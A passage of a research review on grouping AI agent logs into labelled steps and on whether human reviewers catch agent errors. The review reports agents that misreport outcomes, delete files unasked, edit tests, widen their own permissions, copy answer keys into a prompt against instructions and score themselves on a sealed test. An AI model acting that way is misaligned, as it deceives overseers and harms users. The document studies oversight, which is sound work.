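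This rule catches only the actions on its list. To find commands that are hard to undo, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched for forced pushes (which can overwrite a codebase's shared history), hard resets (which discard uncommitted changes) and recursive deletes (which remove a folder and everything in it). Such a search could miss event 14, because deleting the PDFs in one folder doesn't require a recursive delete. Event 10 is a button click, so a search of commands would miss it too. Comparing the files before and after each event would catch the deletion however the agent did it, but only if the agent's software records the state of the files at both points.

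### Too many steps, or the wrong task

Over-segmentation usually happens when the screen changes but the purpose doesn't. A program might split a "compare" step into opening one hotel, going back, and opening another. This mostly wastes the reader's time, although a deletion is also easier to miss among sixty steps than among six. An ordinary program can flag neighbouring steps with the same label and steps with only one event. It would have to exempt steps created by forced boundaries, which often contain one event by design.

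A program can also assign events to the wrong task when two tasks share a workspace. Jiang and colleagues found this error in about 2% of the task labels they checked by hand. In the booking, the hotel and rail tasks could share the expenses folder. If the agent also saved the rail invoice there, a program might assign that event to the hotel task, and the rail task would look unfinished.

Errors in assigning activities to tasks seem to be rare in recordings of a single task. The assignment stage caused no later errors in 37 of the 38 original recordings, but in the other one its failure spoiled most of the goals and steps. A program could catch some of these errors by comparing identifiers. For example, it could flag an event in the hotel task that contains the rail company's invoice number.

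Another simple check is that every event belongs to exactly one step. If L is the set of events in the log and S₁ to Sₖ are the steps, then:

S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ = L, and Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j

Checking that every event appears in exactly one step catches events that the program drops or uses twice. Jiang and colleagues' system applies a similar rule to activities. The three-step summary of the booking passes this check because event 14, the deletion, is in the last step, even though the label doesn't mention it. The check guarantees only that a reader who opens the step will find the deletion.

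### Labels that overstate or omit

"Found a refundable room" presents the agent's goal as a result, although the log doesn't show the cancellation terms. A language model can easily make this mistake if it infers the goal first and then describes the events as if they had achieved it.

Even a carefully designed system often produces labels with unsupported details. GPT-5.5 judged that 23.7% of the procedure steps produced by Jiang and colleagues' system added something absent from the recorded activity. This rate doubled when the researchers removed the stage that reconciles the goal tree with the control-flow tree.

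Agents' own reports contain similar errors, which a grouping program could copy if it reads those reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted 20,641 claims from agents' closing messages, and 32% were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. One agent reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log showed only that it had inspected the results of some automated checks and read some files. Other reports gave figures, such as 39 modified files, that couldn't be confirmed from the logs.

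The researchers recommend linking a claim about an outcome to the event that verified the outcome, which may not be the event that produced it. The links for the booking might look like this:

| Claim | Event that did it | Event that verified it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for a room | 12 | 13, indirectly, because a confirmation existed |
| The room is refundable | – | None |
| Filed the confirmation | 13 | None |
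| Deleted the PDFs in Downloads | 14 | None |

An interface could mark claims that no event verifies. The second row would then read "refundable (not checked)", which is much more useful than a tick. The other gaps matter less because moving a file usually works. If the interface marked every gap equally, people would soon learn to ignore the marks.

None of this would catch the deletion missing from the label "filed the confirmation", because a program can find an omission only by starting from the events and checking whether a label mentions them. Most logs contain many events that no label mentions, including scrolls and page loads, so the program should list unmentioned deletions, payments and consents first. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how often labels omitted a side effect.

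### Retries, repairs and searches

Suppose the first payment had timed out and the agent had paid again. Both attempts have the same purpose, so a program would naturally put them in one step called "paid for the room". The user wouldn't learn that the hotel might have charged her twice.

Jiang and colleagues measured how well their system handled untidy work of this kind in the 38 recordings of people. An automatic method found stretches of six behaviours, and a person checked the results. A goal or procedure step counted towards a behaviour if the behaviour took up more than a third of it. GPT-5.5 then judged the boundaries of the goals and the descriptions of the procedure steps.

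| Type of work | Recordings containing it | Boundaries supported | Descriptions accurate | Nothing invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stretches | – | 79.0% | 79.9% | 81.7% |
| Error correction | 89% | 59.6% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Exploratory search | 87% | 60.2% | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| Redundant repetition | 84% | 55.0% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Trial and error | 66% | 65.7% | 77.6% | 80.3% |
| Task switching | 61% | 67.4% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
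| Backtracking or revision | 53% | 60.6% | 84.8% | 87.9% |

Boundaries were worse for all six behaviours than on clean stretches. The researchers attribute this to repair and exploration lacking a clear result that could mark where a step ends. Descriptions were considerably worse for error correction and exploration, hardly changed for repetition, and somewhat better for backtracking, although there were only 34 backtracking episodes. These figures come from one judge and from recordings of people, so the rates for agents could be quite different.

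Still, the stretches where the system did worst are often the ones a reviewer most needs to understand. After a repair, the reviewer needs to know what failed, what the agent changed to get around it, and whether the change worked. An agent that can't open a file might give itself broader permissions, and one whose code fails a test might edit the test. A retry can repeat a side effect, as with the second payment. A search shows which alternatives the agent rejected, and would show the user that it had read the terms of only one hotel.

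An attempted repair may also leave the original mistake in place. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, 34 included some response to a problem, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the underlying error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken assumption that had caused the problem. Labeling a retry "resolved the problem" is therefore risky, although the study doesn't show that repairs rarely work, because runs with a successful repair were less likely to be in the sample.

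A program can catch many retries that a label leaves out by looking for error messages and repeated events, and requiring the label to mention them. "Paid for the room (second attempt, after a timeout)" is only slightly longer and would prompt the user to check her bank statement. Incoherent steps are also a warning sign of inaccurate descriptions. In Jiang and colleagues' results, step descriptions were inaccurate 50% of the time when GPT-5.5 judged that the matching goal lacked one recognisable objective, compared with 21% for goals it judged coherent.

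### Summaries of summaries

Some errors grow as a system builds longer steps out of shorter ones. The deletion could change like this:

1. "Delete every PDF in Downloads"
2. "Clean up downloaded files"
3. "File the confirmation"
4. "Book a hotel in Leeds"

Each line is a defensible summary of the work at its level. But if the model writes each label from the labels below it, it can't recover the deletion after the second line. Small losses also add up. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each round of summarising would have a 73% chance of surviving three, if the rounds were independent.

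The available measurements cover errors that spread downwards, such as the high failure rate under wrongly scoped goals in Jiang and colleagues' goal trees. Some of these failures may have occurred because the same stretch of work was hard to describe at every level. The measurements don't show how often a correct detail at the bottom is missing at the top.

One remedy is to give the model the original events when it writes each higher label, which takes more processing. A simpler remedy is to copy marked events unchanged into each higher level. The top line would then be "Book a hotel in Leeds", followed by a list of the consent, the payment and the deletion.

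### Systems that link claims to evidence

Several recent systems connect an agent's claims to the records behind them. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes one that runs alongside the coding agent Codex. An ordinary program first copies the session's records without interpreting them, and notes any lines it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them. A language model then groups the records into small units, such as a command and its output, and groups those into phases, such as inspecting, executing and validating. It also adds links such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports", so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the original records.

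In one of two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. In its closing message, the agent reported one passing test run. The graph showed that the first test run covered the main behaviour, and that the agent later noticed a problem with missing nodes, fixed it and added a separate test. In the other case study, the agent's first script failed because of a missing software package, and the graph recorded the failure, the repair and the successful rerun. A label like "implemented and tested the function" would leave out these details.

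Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often the groups and links were correct. They warn that both can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so the interface keeps the original records accessible.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured the accuracy of a system that links a web agent's answer to the pages supporting it. Two researchers reviewed 96 runs and found that 25% of the 1,177 actions were needed to verify the answers. They marked 211 page visits as evidence. GPT-5.4 selected 227, of which about 182 were correct, so it missed about 29 and wrongly included about 45. It also picked out 532 passages or page settings to highlight, and 84% of these were valid. Some of the others weren't on the page, because the model had treated its own reasoning as page content.

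HANSEL also makes some unsupported answers easy to notice. One agent was asked for a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum and answered from general knowledge, so there were no evidence pages to show. But the instructions tell the model to discard abandoned plans, and the researchers didn't count failed attempts as evidence. That makes sense for checking an answer, but it means the system's accuracy doesn't measure how well it would preserve retries.

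In Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, the agent itself provides the links while writing its answer. With each sentence it names a tool call, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence quotes that part, condenses it or draws an inference from it. After checking the format, a verifier gives each link three scores of 0 or 1 and multiplies them:

v = (the call exists) × (the cited evidence is genuine) × (the evidence supports the sentence)

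If the hotel agent wrote "the room is refundable" and cited event 9, the call would exist and the page would be genuine. The citation would be valid only if the terms also supported the sentence, which is the hardest of the three conditions to check.

In one stage of training, a single bad link reduced the reward for the whole answer to zero. This stage raised the measured accuracy of the links from 77.5% to 93.6%. The test used questions about images, which the agent answered with tools such as text recognition and a calculator, so the result may not carry over to long logs of computer use. Only 60% of the 23,655 candidate training examples passed the researchers' filters, one of which removed the cited evidence to see whether the answer or its links changed.

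Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* that every claim a scientific agent makes carry its evidence and a record of how it was verified. They argue that logging every model call isn't enough, partly because a claim in a paper may cite the wrong evidence.

All these systems help a reviewer trace a claim to its evidence. In the hotel booking, no claim depends on the deletion, so a reviewer who only followed links from the agent's claims would miss it. LEDGER would keep the deletion in its records, but HANSEL would probably leave it out because it doesn't affect the answer.

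### When another model does the checking

Checking whether an event supports a claim takes judgement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check the claims that their matching rules couldn't settle. They then judged 99 of those claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

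The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the researchers accepted 36%. Their agreement was not far above chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.185). Most of the errors favoured the agent, as the model accepted 37 claims that the researchers rejected and rejected seven that they accepted.

The model's approval therefore offers almost no reassurance, because the researchers found no support in the log for more than half of the claims it approved. Its rejections were more useful, since the researchers agreed with 26 of the 33. A reviewer could reasonably look more closely at a claim because the model rejected it, but would still need to check the claims it approved.

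The sample was small, and the researchers drew it from each of the model's verdict categories, so the percentages don't apply to all claims. A stronger model might do better. Some of the disagreement may also come from the question itself. When the researchers earlier allowed "partial" as an answer, 77% of their judgements were "partial".

Simple rules are often safer where they apply. A program can check whether a test command ran, or whether a cited event exists, without interpreting the events. A plain text search also exposed an error in the Who&When dataset, a collection of failed agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues used. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so a step labelled "the agent answered the question" would have been wrong. For 21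 of those 25 failures, the dataset's labels identified the cause as an agent other than the one the filter had stopped.

### What a missing detail can cost

The same study suggests why details that look unimportant may be worth keeping. In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

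Wang, Wen and colleagues didn't test summaries or grouped steps, so applying their findings to grouping is an inference. A program that writes labels mainly from the agent's own messages will probably leave out evidence the agent never mentioned. Suppose the terms in event 9 said the room was non-refundable and the agent scrolled past them. The label "compared cancellation terms" would omit the one sentence that could have alerted the user while she could still cancel.

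The delay between a mistake and its visible effects would make this worse. In the Who&When runs, the error typically occurred about 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. A reviewer who opened only the step where the failure appeared would therefore often miss the original error.

These findings call for some caution because a language model, Claude, annotated every run, and the researchers don't report how well its annotations agreed with people's. The tasks were mostly answering questions and programming in isolated environments, and in 92 runs the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system. The study therefore provides little evidence about side effects like the deletion.

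A grouping program could also make ignored evidence easier to find by listing observations that conflict with a step's label. According to the annotations, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have found the error in 74% of the failed runs. The researchers didn't rerun any agents with such a judge, so the number of failures it would have prevented is unknown.

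## Do people find an agent's mistakes when they read grouped steps?

People miss many of an agent's mistakes even when an interface groups the actions into steps. In the experiment closest to this question, they caught about half of the wrong answers, and a better-organised display didn't help them catch more. The experiment was the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), all using Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files.

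Magentic-UI takes its steps from the agent's plan, which the user can edit before work starts. It lists each action, with screenshots, under its planned step. If the user collapses a step, a short summary replaces the actions. In the hotel booking, "book a refundable room" could collapse events 10 to 12 into one line that hides the data-sharing consent. Magentic-UI also prompts the user for approval before irreversible actions, so it might have stopped the agent before the deletion.

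### What people missed in ordinary use

In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. All of them knew about AI agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. They could change the plan, take over the browser and try again, so a wrong result means that neither the agent nor the participant corrected the mistake.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
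| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right total. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the displayed text that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

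Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the steps only if something seemed odd. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but didn't check further, saying, "I'm just gonna trust it". The study didn't compare the interface with another, so it can't show how many of these errors a different display would have prevented.

### Three ways to summarise a run

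The second study also had twelve participants, eight of them from the first. They looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer to a question was correct. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the main actions and their order.
- A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, ticked if the agent had met them, and the assumptions the agent had made. For a question about museum memberships, one assumption was that the family wouldn't bring guests.

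| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People who saw the flowchart accepted nearly all the right answers and most of the wrong ones, so their problem was too much trust, not general confusion. However, each kind of summary had its own three questions, and the flowchart's may have been the hardest. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements. For some questions, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as correct.

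Participants could always use the full Magentic-UI display as well. On average, they liked it least, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that people treat a reasonable-looking process as a reason to trust the result. A reader sees that the steps match what she would have done and concludes that the answer is right. But an agent can choose a good approach and still read the wrong price from the page.

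Sensible-looking steps should reassure a reader less if wrong runs often look sensible too. Suppose half of all runs are wrong, and that 95% of the correct runs and 85% of the wrong ones look sensible. The probability that a sensible-looking run is correct is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or 53%, up from 50% before she read the steps. Labels that name only a purpose probably make this worse, because "compare cancellation terms" sounds equally sensible whether or not the agent read the terms.

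Seeing the process can also expose errors. One participant found a mistake by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a hiking review's author had a child, which the question required. Several people found the specification confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events, and they went back to the full display more often than with the other summaries. Hiding the process is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The explanation also relies on the reasons people gave for their judgements, which may not be what persuaded them.

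### A better display, but no more errors found

For the final experiment, the researchers combined the best parts of these designs. The new interface kept the Magentic-UI steps and added a specification beneath them. Each requirement had a symbol showing whether it was met (green tick), unknown (yellow question mark) or contradicted (red cross). Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots, with the important parts highlighted.

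Twelve new participants from a large technology firm each judged four answers with the new interface and four with a copy of the old one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could browse the web freely. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
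| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All judgements correct | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when an error was missed (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when a right answer was accepted (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The small rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers that people no longer rejected. They caught exactly as many errors with either interface.

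The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values:

g = J × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

J is a correction for small samples. For the time to find an error, the difference is −41 seconds, the standard deviation is about 62 seconds and J is about 0.97, so g is about −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

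| Result | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time, when people found the error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy, all judgements | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, when people missed the error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so the apparent gain in speed could be due to chance. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. The intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as independent.

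If the confidence result holds up, it matters more than the lack of improvement in accuracy. With the old interface, people were noticeably less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both, so users would lose a useful reason to check again.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. They had deliberately filled in the specification from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants were also free to use the web, and many simply did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

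The experiment provides little evidence about grouping in particular, since both interfaces contained the Magentic-UI steps. It also provides no evidence about side effects, because every task was a question with an answer. A list of requirements would probably omit the deletion in the hotel booking, just as a list of subgoals would.

The agents are also fairly old. The second study used runs by GPT-4o, and the final one used GPT-5, which was among the best models at the time but is now more than a year old. Newer agents may make fewer of these errors, but the ones they still make could be harder to spot.

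### Interfaces that help people understand a run

Two other studies are more encouraging. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that visually separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and shows how long each part took. Eight people each viewed two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard with the same kinds of information, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run. The agent used Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model.

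With AgentGUI, accuracy rose from 80% to 93% and the average time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds. A single score of 50% on the older dashboard contributed to the difference in accuracy. The quiz told participants where to find the relevant information, so they didn't have to decide what to check.

In some runs, the agent did things a reviewer would want to know about. In one, it had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. Against its instructions, it copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, then scored 100% on those questions but only 42% on the real test. In another, it scored itself twice on a test that was supposed to stay sealed. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether participants noticed either problem. Someone could correctly say how long the agent had worked and which files it had produced without realising it had cheated.

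*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for research agents that work for an hour or more. It shows a run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one turn by the agent, and branches show which ideas the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers reviewed two runs on topics they had chosen, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its runs averaged 84 minutes and 170 items, including papers and findings.

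On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Participants also reported less mental effort with Atlas. The chat transcript contained the same abandoned ideas, but people often couldn't find them there, so the arrangement mattered in this case. All of these measures are participants' own impressions, which Suh and colleagues state don't establish whether Atlas makes checking more accurate.

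Closing reports leave out a great deal, and one case suggests that grouped steps can help people find what is missing. During a week in which six of the participants used Atlas for their own research, one of them concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded. The tree of steps showed that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset.

### Understanding a run and judging it

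The results may differ because the studies measured different abilities. AgentGUI's questions tested whether people could find out what the agent did. The Magentic-UI experiments tested whether people could tell that something was wrong without being told where to look.

A study of programmers lets us separate these abilities more closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed the supplied checks. For example, code meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

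The researchers followed 71 of these tasks to see how far each participant got.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 (39%). In five tasks, they had evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. Far more often, they never tested anything relevant and instead, for instance, reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

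So to find an agent's mistakes, a reviewer must understand what is on the screen, choose what to examine, and know what a correct result would look like. AgentGUI's quiz specified what to examine, which may be why its results look so much better. The final Magentic-UI experiment is also consistent with this explanation, since people seemed to reach the relevant evidence faster but found no more errors.

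This is only a plausible explanation. The studies used different participants, agents, tasks and comparison interfaces, and any of these could account for the gap. No study varied only the display and measured how well people could tell both what had happened in a run and whether it was wrong.

Knowledge of the subject also matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Suh and colleagues heard similar accounts when they interviewed twelve researchers and engineers before building Atlas. One had confirmed that an agent followed the plan but later found an error in how it had carried out the work. Another noticed that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, but only because the result looked suspicious to an expert,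 and better steps wouldn't have supplied that expertise.

### How developers review agents at work

Many people who use agents professionally don't read the agents' actions. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 63% compared the agent's output with the requirements and 56% inspected the changes to the code. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. An interface that shows steps only to people who look for them may therefore reach few of its intended readers.

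Developers seem interested in reading some of an agent's work, rather than all or none of it. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred to check in at important milestones. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was that subtle bugs would pass review.

How closely people watch an agent also changes with experience. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to step back as they became more confident in an agent. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that this can happen quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect needs a larger test. If the effect is real, people could become less likely to catch each remaining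 mistake as an agent becomes more reliable.

Developers' current habits for reviewing agents' work may not carry over to longer tasks. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards. Twelve of them worked for the same company.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that interfaces should organise an agent's work around how users expect the agent to do it, rather than just show what it did. One way would be to list unrequested actions separately, as a display could also do with unplanned ones. This would show users where to look, which most of the programmers misjudged, but it is still only a proposal.

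### How to test grouping by itself

To isolate the effect of grouping, researchers would have to give people the same logs, screenshots and final answers, and change only how the events are arranged. Four displays would be enough to distinguish the main possibilities.

| Display | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Every event in order, without steps | How well people do without grouping |
| Steps cut at random places, with labels such as "events 1–5" | Whether a shorter list helps by itself |
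| Steps cut by purpose, with the same neutral labels | Whether sensible boundaries help |
| The same steps, with labels that name their purpose | Whether the labels help or reassure people too much |

Participants should be able to expand every step, and the software should record which ones they open. Some runs should be clean, and others should contain a wrong answer, an unrequested side effect or a check the agent never made. Participants should first say whether anything went wrong and, if so, point to the event. They should answer questions about what happened only afterward, because a question about the Downloads folder would reveal the deletion. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, since a participant who rejects every run will catch every error.

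Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose people catch 54% of errors with one display, as in the last Magentic-UI experiment, and 70% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 140 independent judgements of faulty runs for each display, and more if each person judged several runs. The Magentic-UI experiment had 24.
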